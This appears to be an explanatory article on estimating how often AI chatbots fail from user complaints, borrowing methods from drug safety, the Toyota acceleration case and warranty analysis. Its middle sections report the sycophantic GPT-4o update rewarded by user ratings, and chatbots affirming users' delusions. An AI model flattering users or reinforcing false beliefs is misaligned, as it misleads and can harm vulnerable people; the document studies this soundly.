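Even serious harms often go unreported. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. Reporting rates vary greatly between reactions and places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national program had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian center, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

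Newer work has not replaced the old median. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention*, published in November 2026, still cites the 94% figure. Later research has concentrated on why people don't report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a review that had linked under-reporting to what professionals know and think about reporting. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a survey in which only 43% of general practitioners knew they had a duty to report.

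The 6% reporting rate doesn't carry over to chatbots. Chatbot users lack doctors' medical training and professional duty, which lowers the rate, but they may have a feedback button beside every answer, which raises it. Researchers can still use the same method, searching a limited setting thoroughly and then checking how many of the failures found there led to a report.

### Why a changing reporting rate misleads

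An unknown reporting rate does less damage if it stays the same. Let c be the reporting rate, so that true reports equal c times failures. Between two months,

ratio of true reports = (c₂ / c₁) × (ratio of failures)

If c₁ and c₂ are equal they cancel, and true reports double when failures double, whether users report 1% or 50% of them. The level is wrong but the trend is right. (False reports have to come out first, since a steady background of them makes any trend look flatter.) If the rate changes, complaints can rise while nothing happens to the product, or fall while it gets worse:

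| Invented case | Failures, January to March | Reporting rate | True reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes but the chatbot | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1% to 1% | 10 to 20 |
| A newspaper writes about bad medical advice | 1,000 to 1,000 | 1% to 3% | 10 to 30 |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1% to 0.4% | 10 to 8 |

The last row is a particular worry for AI because one update can change both the failure rate and the chance that users notice a failure. A new model may write its wrong answers more fluently, which makes them harder to notice, whereas a new gearbox doesn't make drivers worse at hearing a grinding noise.

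A change in severity can also distort the trend when users report severe failures at a higher rate than mild ones. Suppose they report 1% of mild failures and 10% of severe ones. In January, 2,000 mild failures produce 20 reports and 100 severe failures produce 10. In March, 1,000 mild failures produce 10 reports and 200 severe failures produce 20. The total is 30 reports in both months, although severe failures have doubled. The same distortion occurs when groups of users report at different rates and the mix of users changes.

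The number of reports can rise when the rules for reporting change. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, reports in the European database of drug side effects increased after legal changes took effect in 2012, mainly because patients and other non-professionals sent in more non-serious ones. A company that makes its feedback button more prominent should expect a similar increase in reports of minor problems.

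### Toyota and the effect of publicity

The best-documented case of a changing reporting rate involves Toyota cars that drivers said accelerated by themselves. In a 2011 report, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) analyzed a decade of complaints. NHTSA normally expects the ratio of complaints to failures to stay constant, but it found that publicity had changed the ratio.

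In August 2009, four people died near San Diego when a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal of a Lexus, a Toyota brand. Toyota announced a large recall in October and more recalls in January 2010, and Congress held hearings. Of the Toyota complaints that NHTSA charted, 71% arrived after the October recall, and 43% arrived in February and March 2010 alone. Complaints about other problems and other manufacturers' cars also increased.

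Many of the complaints described old incidents. Over the decade, people filed 64% of complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, they filed 42% of unintended acceleration complaints within a month, while 26% described incidents more than a year old. NHTSA received 11 complaints about deaths in the almost ten years before the October recall and 39 in the next five months. Half of the newly reported fatal incidents were more than two years old.

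In the year after the peak, complaints about speed control in Toyotas fell by about 96% relative to sales. Consumer Reports (2011) took this as a sign that media coverage may have raised the earlier numbers. The fall is weaker evidence than the dates, because Toyota was also repairing millions of cars that year, and successful repairs would reduce complaints.

The complaints were still useful, and the defects were real. NHTSA opened its investigation of trapped pedals in 2007 because of five complaints that cars kept accelerating at high speed after the driver had released the pedal. A separate recall covered 2.3 million cars whose pedals could stick, yet NHTSA had identified only one complaint that it believed involved that defect. The content of a few complaints was therefore a better guide to what was wrong with the cars than the total number of complaints.

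A chatbot company can run the same check on dates more easily because it knows when each conversation took place. If complaints about double doses jump in March, it can count them by conversation date. If most of the additional complaints are about conversations from the previous autumn, that points to publicity. It is more worrying if they are all about conversations after a March update, although publicity can also make people complain about recent answers they would otherwise have ignored.

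### When users reward the fault

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how favorable feedback contributed to the fault in training and helped the update pass testing.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. In one of them, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well on such signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect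 of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, mostly in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and released the update.

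The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later called launching "the wrong call" and said it would treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

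Ratings can conceal such a fault. Suppose 8% of ordinary answers get a thumbs-up and 2% a thumbs-down, while flattering answers get 12% and 1%. An update raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 30%. Per million answers, thumbs-up ratings rise from 82,000 to 92,000 and thumbs-down ratings fall from 19,500 to 17,000. Both numbers improve even though the fault has become six times as common. The earlier formula for the failure rate assumes that a failure is more likely to draw a complaint than a good answer is. Here the reverse is true, so an analyst who relies on that assumption will wrongly conclude that the update improved the answers.

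Evidence from another company suggests that the problem extended beyond one update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what it calls disempowerment potential, the risk that an AI system distorts a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The flagged conversations received a thumbs-up from users more often than conversations in general. In the severe cases, Claude affirmed users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. Most users who had evidently acted on such beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

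Public complaints helped stop the GPT-4o update because its flattery was easy to recognize and demonstrate. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit posts from about the same time that described people who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI made no comparable public response to those posts. A person who believes the delusion is unlikely to report it, but a partner or parent may. This is a reason to accept complaints from people close to the user, as Dai and colleagues suggest.

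### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to find unreported failures is to review a random sample of uses, whether or not anyone complained. This can uncover all three kinds of loss, including failures that users liked, as long as the reviewer can recognize them.

In the first section's example, one in 1,000 conversations about medicines contains the double-dose advice. The company draws 20,000 of its million conversations at random, and its reviewers find the advice in 20, which suggests about 1,000 failures in all. The company also reads its 20 complaints and finds that ten are genuine, so the estimated reporting rate is 10 / 1,000, or 1%. With only 20 failures in the sample, the true number could plausibly lie between about 600 and 1,500, which puts the reporting rate between about 0.7% and 1.7%. Chance variation in the ten complaints widens the range further.

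Drug researchers make a similar comparison. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared side effects reported voluntarily per 10,000 daily doses sold with those found by active monitoring per 10,000 doses used. The two rates aren't exactly comparable, because people don't use every dose they buy. An AI company can avoid that problem by using the number of conversations of the same kind as the denominator for both reported failures and those found by monitoring.

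The method depends on three assumptions. First, every use must have a known chance of selection. This fails if the company doesn't keep some conversations or if users have opted out of review. Second, the record must contain enough to judge the answer. Reviewers need the leaflet to recognize dangerous advice about a double dose, and a recording of the fox may not show how the child reacted. Third, the reviewers' error rate must be low or known. If they wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000, and the fault occurs in one in 10,000, a review of 100,000 conversations will produce about 100 false findings and ten true ones. A second, more careful reviewer should therefore check everything the first flags and a random sample of what the first passes.

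AI models now make large audits affordable. *Who's in Charge?* used one model to screen 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations from a week in December 2025, and a stronger model to rate those that passed the screening. The second model found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in roughly 1,100 conversations, or 0.076% of the sample. In a validation test, the screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the true share may be slightly higher. The ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" case rated as "severe" as a success. An estimate of severe cases could therefore be less accurate than the 95% suggests.

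### Comparing two overlapping sources

Capture-recapture is a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. With failures, two separate lists take the place of the two catches. If the first list contains n₁ failures, the second n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

total failures = n₁ × n₂ / m

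Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of last month's AI-written notes contained a medication error. Physicians reported errors in 60 notes. Pharmacists, who check prescriptions separately, reported errors in 100. Twelve notes are on both lists, so the physicians reported 12% of the notes that the pharmacists did. If they also reported 12% of all the notes with errors, the total is 60 × 100 / 12 = 500. The two lists together contain 148 different notes, which leaves about 350 that neither group reported.

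The overlap of 12 is small, so the estimate is rough. A common correction for small numbers, due to the statistician Douglas Chapman, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

(61 × 101 / 13) − 1 ≈ 473

The usual 95% interval around this figure runs from about 270 to 680.

The calculation requires both lists to cover the same notes and period, every entry to be a real failure, and staff to match the entries correctly. It also requires that an error's presence on one list not affect its chance of being on the other. This condition is the hardest to meet because obvious errors are more likely to appear on both lists. For example, 1,000 notes might each contain an error, obvious in 100 of them and subtle in 900. Physicians comment on 40% of the obvious errors and 2% of the subtle ones, while pharmacists catch 60% and 4%. On average, the physicians' list has 58 entries, the pharmacists'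 has 96, and about 25 errors appear on both. The formula then gives a total of about 225, less than a quarter of the true number.

Estimating obvious and subtle errors separately would solve the problem in principle, but the expected overlap among the subtle ones is less than one note, too few for an estimate. The estimate can also be too high if physicians correct the errors they comment on before a pharmacist sees the notes, because this shrinks the overlap. The method also leaves out any errors that neither group could notice.

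The scribe study also had two sources, comments in the app and a survey of physicians, but they couldn't be combined in this way because the survey questions were about general experience, not particular notes, and most respondents used other companies' scribes. For a chatbot, conversation numbers would make matching simple. Complaints and thumbs-down ratings would still be a poor pair, because the same annoyed user is likely to leave both. Complaints and a random audit are independent by design, but if users report 1% of failures, an audit that finds 20 failures will usually contain none that led to a complaint.

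### Asking a random sample of users

A company can also ask users about their experience instead of waiting for them to complain. If it chooses the users at random and most of them answer, it learns about many of the failures that people noticed but didn't bother to report, but much less about those they overlooked or enjoyed.

NHTSA surveyed owners during its floor mat investigation. According to the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, it sent questionnaires to over 1,800 owners of the 2007 Lexus ES 350. About 600 replied, and 10% of them said they had experienced unintended acceleration. That is about 60 owners of one model, whereas NHTSA had opened the investigation after only five complaints about that model and the Camry combined. Six percent said floor mats occasionally interfered with the pedal, which fitted the cause that investigators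 suspected from interviewing drivers and inspecting cars.

The 10% can't be applied to all owners, because two thirds didn't answer and people who had a frightening experience may have been more likely to reply. If none of the nonrespondents had experienced the problem, the rate among the 1,800 would be about 3%. Telephoning a random sample of the nonrespondents would reduce the uncertainty. Prompting can also produce false reports, since a driver whose engine once idled a little fast might tick the box for unintended acceleration.

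Surveying every user doesn't guarantee more responses than waiting for comments. In the scribe study, the hospital surveyed all users of AI scribes, and 279 physicians answered. Only 50 of them used Abridge, fewer than the 55 who had commented on it in the app. But the survey collected praise for accurate notes as well as complaints about invented findings, while the comments were mostly about problems.

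Which loss a survey question measures depends on its wording. "Were you satisfied?" would have made the GPT-4o update look like a success. A question about an event, such as whether the chatbot advised taking two tablets together, doesn't require the user to know that the advice was wrong. Combining questions with an audit can also separate d, the share of failures that users notice, from r, the share of noticed failures that they report. If reviewers find 100 failures and the company asks those users about them, it might learn that 50 had noticed and one had complained, so that d is 50% and r is 2%. The question may alert people to a mistake they had missed, and some will then claim to have seen it at the time. For an AI scribe, the record of edits may be more reliable than memory. Dai and colleagues suggest including it with each report, but a hospital could examine it for all notes. A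 physician who changed a wrong dose before signing had noticed the error, whether or not she wrote a comment.

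## How rare a fault can reports reveal?

An analyst who roughly knows the reporting rate can calculate in advance which faults complaints could expose. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a week with a chatbot, and it recommends a medicine that doesn't exist in one conversation per million, or 100 times a week. If half of the users notice, perhaps because a pharmacist tells them, and 1% of those complain, the company receives an average of one true report every two weeks.

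If the company files these reports under "wrong medical advice", they are mixed with complaints from users who received correct advice. At one false report per 100,000 conversations, the company receives 1,000 such complaints a week. Under a Poisson model, which assumes that reports arrive independently, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its average, here about 32. The company might receive 970 complaints in one ordinary week and 1,030 in another, so nobody would notice the extra half a report.

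### The smallest visible rise

A common threshold for an alarm is a rise of three standard deviations, which chance alone produces in roughly one week in 700. The lowest failure rate that would raise the expected count that far is

p_min = 3 × √(N × f) / (N × d × r)

Here three standard deviations are 95 extra reports. Producing that many would take about 19,000 failures, or one in 5,300 conversations, which is 190 times the fault's actual rate. Even then, the count would cross the threshold in only about half of all weeks, because chance can also lower the count. The chatbot would have to fail in about one in 3,600 conversations to give a 90% chance of an alarm in any one week.

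Quadrupling the number of conversations only halves the limit. For the one-in-a-million fault to produce a three-standard-deviation rise in complaints, the company would need to add up 36,000 weeks of them, or nearly 700 years' worth. A higher reporting rate helps more. If ten times as many of the affected users complained, the limit would fall tenfold. But a more prominent feedback button also attracts false reports, and if those increase tenfold too, the limit falls only by a factor of about three.

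Real complaint counts usually vary more than a Poisson model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion, so these figures overstate how rare a detectable fault can be. If news stories and holidays raise the standard deviation to 100, a fault must affect at least one conversation in about 1,700 to be detectable in a single week's count.

### The gain from narrow categories

Now suppose the chatbot always gives the nonexistent medicine the same made-up name, and the company counts complaints that contain it. Someone who has never seen the name is very unlikely to complain about it, so for the moment assume that there are no false reports. The company expects two true reports in four weeks, and the chance of receiving at least one is

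1 − e^(−2) = 86%

After six weeks the chance is 95%. The only difference from before is how the company sorted the complaints.

| Complaints counted together | False reports a week | Time needed to reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong medical advice | 1,000 | 36,000 weeks |
| A category with 1% of the false reports | 10 | 360 weeks |
| A category with 0.1% of the false reports | 1 | 36 weeks |
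| The made-up name | 0 | 86% chance of a report within 4 weeks |

The table assumes that each category catches every true report. In practice some users describe the problem differently, and their complaints end up elsewhere. If a category keeps a share s of the true reports and a share g of the false ones, the detection limit changes by a factor of √g / s. A category with 60% of the true reports and 1% of the false ones lowers the limit sixfold, to about one conversation in 32,000. Narrowing the category improves detection as long as s is larger than √g, so a company that gets rid of 99% of the false reports can afford to lose almost 90% of the true ones. (The rule breaks down when only a handful of reports remain.)

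### When nobody knows the fault in advance

The company can search for the made-up name only after somebody has noticed it. OpenAI had a similar problem with users who lost touch with reality. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Khaleej Times, also posted by MIT Media Lab), executives received emails in March 2025 from users who had had strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. Those emails were distinctive, but the same article says the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

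A company could instead prepare 1,000 categories and watch them all, but it would then face what statisticians call multiplicity. Analysts who examine many possible associations are more likely to find one that is due to chance, as Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain for drug studies in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. With a threshold of three standard deviations, 1,000 categories would set off more than one false alarm a week. Raising the threshold to about 4.7 standard deviations would give the whole set the same false-alarm rate as a single category at three.

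This delays detection less than one might expect. If the 1,000 false reports are spread evenly over the categories, the one-in-a-million fault takes about 90 weeks to detect, compared with 36 weeks for a company that knew which category to watch and 36,000 for one that had no categories. The bigger risk is that the fault fits none of the categories, or that its few reports are divided among several. A chatbot's developer will also probably have replaced the model before 90 weeks have passed.

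Reviewers can also look for complaints unlike any they have seen before. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next complaint will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of complaints. If 2,000 complaints include 30 types that each occurred once, the next complaint has about a 1.5% chance of being of a new type.

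*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to testing before release. Its method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. A developer can check the limit after every test and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. A failure can count as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. The guarantee requires the developer to draw tests from the system's expected use, or to correct for a known difference. Complaints don't meet this condition because users decide whether to send them. The 1.5% therefore applies to the next complaint, not the next conversation, and a fault that users rarely report could remain unseen for years.

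### What silence rules out

Sometimes there are no reports at all. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). An analyst who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which silence would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 3.0 and p = 3 / n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of endoscopic operations. After 300 operations without a death, the risk could still be as high as 1%.

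Language models now produce similar clean records. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) lists combinations of model and question template that had no failures in a budget of 100,000 evaluations. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or at most one failure in 100,000. Even if all the evaluations were independent trials of a single combination, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to three in 100,000. Establishing five nines would take 300,000 trials without a failure. To show that the invented medicine appears in fewer than one conversation per million, the company would need three million clean tests. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), researchers have known since at least 1993 that it takes very many trials to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

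The rule assumes that somebody would have recorded any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of a study with no adverse events ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For complaints, the first question concerns the reporting rate, so the limit becomes

p = 3 / (N × d × r)

With a reporting rate of 0.5%, a week of 100 million conversations is equivalent to only 500,000 perfectly monitored ones. If no complaint mentions the made-up name, the company can exclude only rates above about six per million, and up to 600 users that week may still have received the recommendation. If the reporting rate might be as low as 0.1%, the limit rises to 30 per million, so a careful analyst uses the lowest plausible reporting rate. An audit of 500,000 random conversations by a reviewer who missed nothing would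 also give a limit of six per million if it found no cases, and a larger audit would give a lower one.

Conversations may not be independent either. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) restricts its method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because outcomes can depend on one another when a model has a memory or works through a long task as an agent. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from two million people who have 50 each, and something in the chatbot's memory of some users makes it recommend the medicine to them every time. If each affected user has a 0.5% chance of complaining across all 50 conversations, receiving no complaints rules out only rates above 300 per million.

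Whether a limit is useful also depends on the background rate. Hammad and his co-authors give the example of a drug tested in 6,000 patients for six months without a case of liver failure. The rule of three excludes rates above one per 1,000 patient-years. If the background rate is one per 100,000 patient-years, the drug could still multiply the risk by almost 100.

A lack of reports about a rare fault should barely change an analyst's beliefs about how often it occurs. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the made-up name appears in one conversation per million or one per two million. After a week with no reports, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. After a week with exactly one report, it rises to 61%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports almost the same asymmetry for a safety test of 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.1%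 and 0.05%, because the higher rate there also implies about half an expected failure. Kaur also derives the rate at which no failures and a single failure are equally informative. With this chatbot's numbers, that is about 1.4 failures per million conversations. For more common faults, a week with no reports is stronger evidence than a week with one.

### How likely a single complaint is to be true

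Bayes' rule gives the probability that a complaint describes a real failure:

P(true | complaint) = (p × d × r) / (p × d × r + (1 − p) × f)

For a complaint about wrong medical advice, considering only this fault, the probability that the conversation contained the failure is 0.5 / 1,000.5, or about one in 2,000. The complaint is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of the failure by d × r / f, which is 500. But those odds were one to a million before the user complained, so her complaint is still almost certainly about something else.

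OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point about software that flags conversations. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a condition that affects one person in 250,000. With a perfect test, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it. If the test also misses a tenth of the real cases, that share falls only slightly, to 4.5%.

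The same is true of complaints. If twice as many affected users complained, the probability that a given complaint was true would rise from 0.05% to 0.1%. If the company instead moved the true reports into a category with one false report a week, the probability would rise to 33%.

For the made-up name, the formula gives 100%, but only if false reports never occur. If no complaint mentioned the name in the 100 fault-free weeks before the latest update, then by the rule of three, false reports could still arrive at a rate of up to 0.03 a week. The probability that a complaint is true is then at least 0.5 / 0.53, or about 94%.

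That figure assumes the fault exists. Suppose the company initially gives this only a 1% chance, and expects 0.53 reports a week if the fault exists and 0.03 if it doesn't. One report in the first week raises that probability to about 10%, and another in the second week raises it to about 54%. The second report counts for this much only if it is independent of the first. A report from a user who read about the first complaint online and tried to reproduce it would count for less.

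Staff at a company with transcripts can check a complaint by opening the conversation and looking up the medicine. If they check every medicine named in the 1,000 weekly complaints, they will find a true report about every two weeks, although the weekly total would never have revealed the fault. Reading the transcript works because the failure is in the text. It is much less conclusive when the complaint is about something that happened to the user afterwards.

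### Harms that also occur without AI

Some people who use chatbots die by suicide or develop psychosis, as do some people who don't. The number of cases to expect by coincidence is

expected cases = number of users × background rate × time

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If ten in 100,000 people died by suicide each year, a rate assumed here for illustration, and ChatGPT's users were no different, about 90,000 users a year, or 1,700 a week, would die by suicide even without any effect from the chatbot. At an assumed rate of 25 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, 225,000 users would develop it each year. The real numbers depend on the users' ages, countries and health, but journalists and lawyers could find many people who had used ChatGPT shortly before a crisis, whether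 or not it contributed.

Such a large background can also hide a serious effect. If ChatGPT raised the number of suicides among its users by 1%, 900 more people would die each year. If relatives reported one death in 1,000 to the company, it would receive about 90 reports a year without the effect and 91 with it, but the count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of more than nine.

Hammad and his co-authors discuss the usual remedy in drug safety, which is to divide the observed rate of reports by the rate expected in the same kind of patient. For users who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the right comparison is other people with suicidal thoughts, not the general public. In this invented example the ratio would be 90 / 90,000, or 0.001, which would look very safe only because people report so few of the deaths. A high ratio can also mislead, because media attention and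 lawsuits encourage reports.

### What OpenAI's shares measure

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of what share of ChatGPT users show signs of distress. The last column applies those estimates to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI counted four months later, which assumes the shares had not changed.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per 900 million |
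|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

These are counts of signs that OpenAI's methods detected in what people wrote, not diagnoses, and a novelist's question might resemble a sign of distress. They also don't measure how often ChatGPT failed, since it may have answered many of these users well. Adding up the weekly figures wouldn't give a yearly total, because some of the same people may appear each week, and some appear in more than one row.

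OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that later measurements may not be comparable, since small differences in method have a large effect on the measured rates of such rare events. For example, if 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 0.05% of everyone else would produce an uncorrected estimate of about 0.07%.

Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% to make a second estimate of the number of harmful conversations about suicide and self-harm, which they had first looked for in the AI Incident Database. They estimated 2.4 million with US users in 2024 and four million in 2025. When they searched the OECD's public incident database and removed duplicates and composite stories, they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The gap suggests that incident databases can reveal little about private conversations.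 But the estimates in the millions are probably too high, because the researchers applied error rates from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations to all conversations of this kind. OpenAI says that its error rates on such tests don't represent average use.

The October 2025 shares appear to be the latest of their kind. OpenAI's February 2026 update contained none, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, reported better results on internal tests but not how many users were in distress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives newer figures for time spent. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures don't show how many users are in distress, because a low average can't rule out harm to a small group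 and a long session isn't evidence of distress.

### Why case reports can't settle causation

Even accurate figures on distress wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had caused any of it. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. Drug researchers call the equivalent problem confounding by indication. In one of Hammad and colleagues' examples, severe depression makes both an antidepressant prescription and suicide more likely, so the drug can appear to cause suicides that the depression caused. For the same reason, a higher suicide rate among heavy users of a chatbot wouldn't prove that the chatbot had harmed them.

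The same dispute arises in individual cases. The family of Adam Raine, a user who died by suicide, has sued OpenAI. According to PolitiFact, the company called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility, arguing that he had shown risk factors long before he started using ChatGPT. A chatbot could still have made things worse, since a person already at risk may be easier to harm. But nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, and therefore whether it failed, even when its role in the death remains in dispute.

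Simulated users make a controlled comparison possible because researchers can test many models with the same user, which is impossible with real people. In August 2026 Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, published the results of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases. They are good evidence that the choice of model affects how a chatbot answers a person with delusions. Estimating how many real people became ill because of those answers would require data on what happened to users and to comparable people who didn't use the chatbot.

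## Tracking failure rates by version and time in use

Developers replace models, new users arrive every week, and some faults appear only after long use. The detection limits above don't account for this, because they treat the chatbot as one unchanging product with one complaint count. Manufacturers have the same problem with design changes and wear, so they sort warranty claims into a table before they look for trends.

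### The warranty table

Each row of a warranty table is a cohort, such as the units a factory made in one month, and each column is a period of use. Each cell holds a rate:

cell rate = claims during that period of use / units at risk when it began

A unit is at risk if somebody is still using it and could make a claim. The layout appears as the "Nevada chart" in ReliaSoft's *Warranty Data Analysis*, a guide for reliability engineers.

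Suppose the maker of the talking fox sells one batch on the first day of each month from September to November, and each batch has a newer version of the model. For now, assume that each fox keeps the version it came with. The table shows how many foxes owners had returned by the end of November because of something the fox said, with the rate per 1,000 foxes in brackets.

| Version and month of sale | First month of use | Second month | Third month |
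|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, September | 40 of 10,000 (4.0) | 20 of 9,960 (2.0) | 10 of 9,940 (1.0) |
| Version 2, October | 40 of 10,000 (4.0) | 20 of 9,960 (2.0) | |
| Version 3, November | 40 of 5,000 (8.0) | | |

Owners returned version 3 foxes at twice the rate of earlier versions in the first month of use. Yet the overall return rate fell from 4.0 per 1,000 foxes in use in September to 3.0 in October and 2.8 in November, because most returns come in the first month and the average fox was getting older. *Early detection of reliability changes for a non-poisson life model* (Honari and Donovan, 2007) says the major difficulty for companies is isolating a change in new units when many older ones are already in use.

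The position of a high rate in the table is a clue to its cause. A fault in one version raises the rates across a row, and a fault that develops with use raises the rates down a column. A newspaper article about dangerous toys published in November raises the rates along a diagonal, because the cells for that month run from the bottom left to the top right. Here the two older versions had normal rates in November, so general publicity is an unlikely explanation. ReliaSoft's *Monitoring Warranty Returns Using Statistical Process Control (SPC)* also recommends comparing actual with expected returns both by shipment and by period of return.

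Steady trends are harder to interpret than sudden jumps because the month of sale plus the time in use gives the calendar month. If owners become slightly more likely to complain each month, the table looks the same as it would if each version were slightly worse than the last and every unit deteriorated slightly with age.

The analyst also has to choose what the rows represent. *Computational and Monte-Carlo Aspects of Systems for Monitoring Reliability Data* (Yashchin, 2010) describes this choice for personal computers at IBM. The analyst sorts failures by the date the supplier made the part to find a problem at the supplier, and by the date the computer shipped to find one at the assembly plant. For a new version of an operating system, Yashchin recommends rows for calendar dates, each covering all the machines in use on that date. An overnight update to a chatbot also needs rows for calendar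 dates.

### Units that have not failed yet

Some cells in the table are empty because of censoring. At the end of November, nobody knows how version 3 will behave in its second month. In Yashchin's example of a group of 120 machines, six had failed, two had dropped out of observation early, and 112 were still running. The share that has failed so far, six out of 120, may be much lower than the share that will eventually fail.

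Suppose the toymaker wants to know what share of version 1 and version 2 foxes come back within three months. Dividing the 130 returns by the 20,000 foxes sold gives 0.65%. This is too low, because version 2 has been in use for only two months. The standard method multiplies the chances of getting through each month, and counts only the foxes that reached it:

1 − (1 − 80/20,000) × (1 − 40/19,920) × (1 − 10/9,940) = 0.70%

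The method assumes that units which drop out of observation would have failed as often as those that stay, which is often doubtful for AI products. A parent who finds the fox disturbing may put it in a cupboard instead of returning it, and a user who gets bad advice from a chatbot may cancel without complaining. Both disappear from the data just after a failure and look like customers who lost interest. A company with a three-year warranty also usually has no reliable record of failures after the third year.

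Staggered start dates also distort the rates. The table assumes that customers bought and started using all 5,000 version 3 foxes on November 1. If shops had sold them evenly through the month, the foxes would have accumulated only about 2,500 months of use by November 30, and dividing their returns by 5,000 would understate the monthly rate by about half.

### Unknown sale dates

A toymaker that sells through shops knows when it shipped each fox but often not when a customer bought it. Suppose it shipped 10,000 foxes with version 3 and shops have sold only half of them. Dividing the 40 returns by shipments gives a rate of 4.0 per 1,000, the same as for the earlier versions, so the table doesn't show the fault.

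Returned foxes come with a sale date, but relying on those dates alone makes the average delay before sale look too short, because foxes that sold quickly have had more time to fail and come back. Ye and Ng (2014), in *On Analysis of Incomplete Field Failure Data*, therefore estimate the delay before sale and the product's lifetime together. Their program starts with a guess at both distributions and draws a random sale date and lifetime from them for every unit that has not come back. If a draw implies that the company would already have received a claim, the program discards it and draws again. It then re-estimates both distributions from the real and simulated data, and repeats the process about a thousand times. In simulations with batches of 200 units, the estimates were generally close to the true values, and on average they were more accurate when the warranty was longer.

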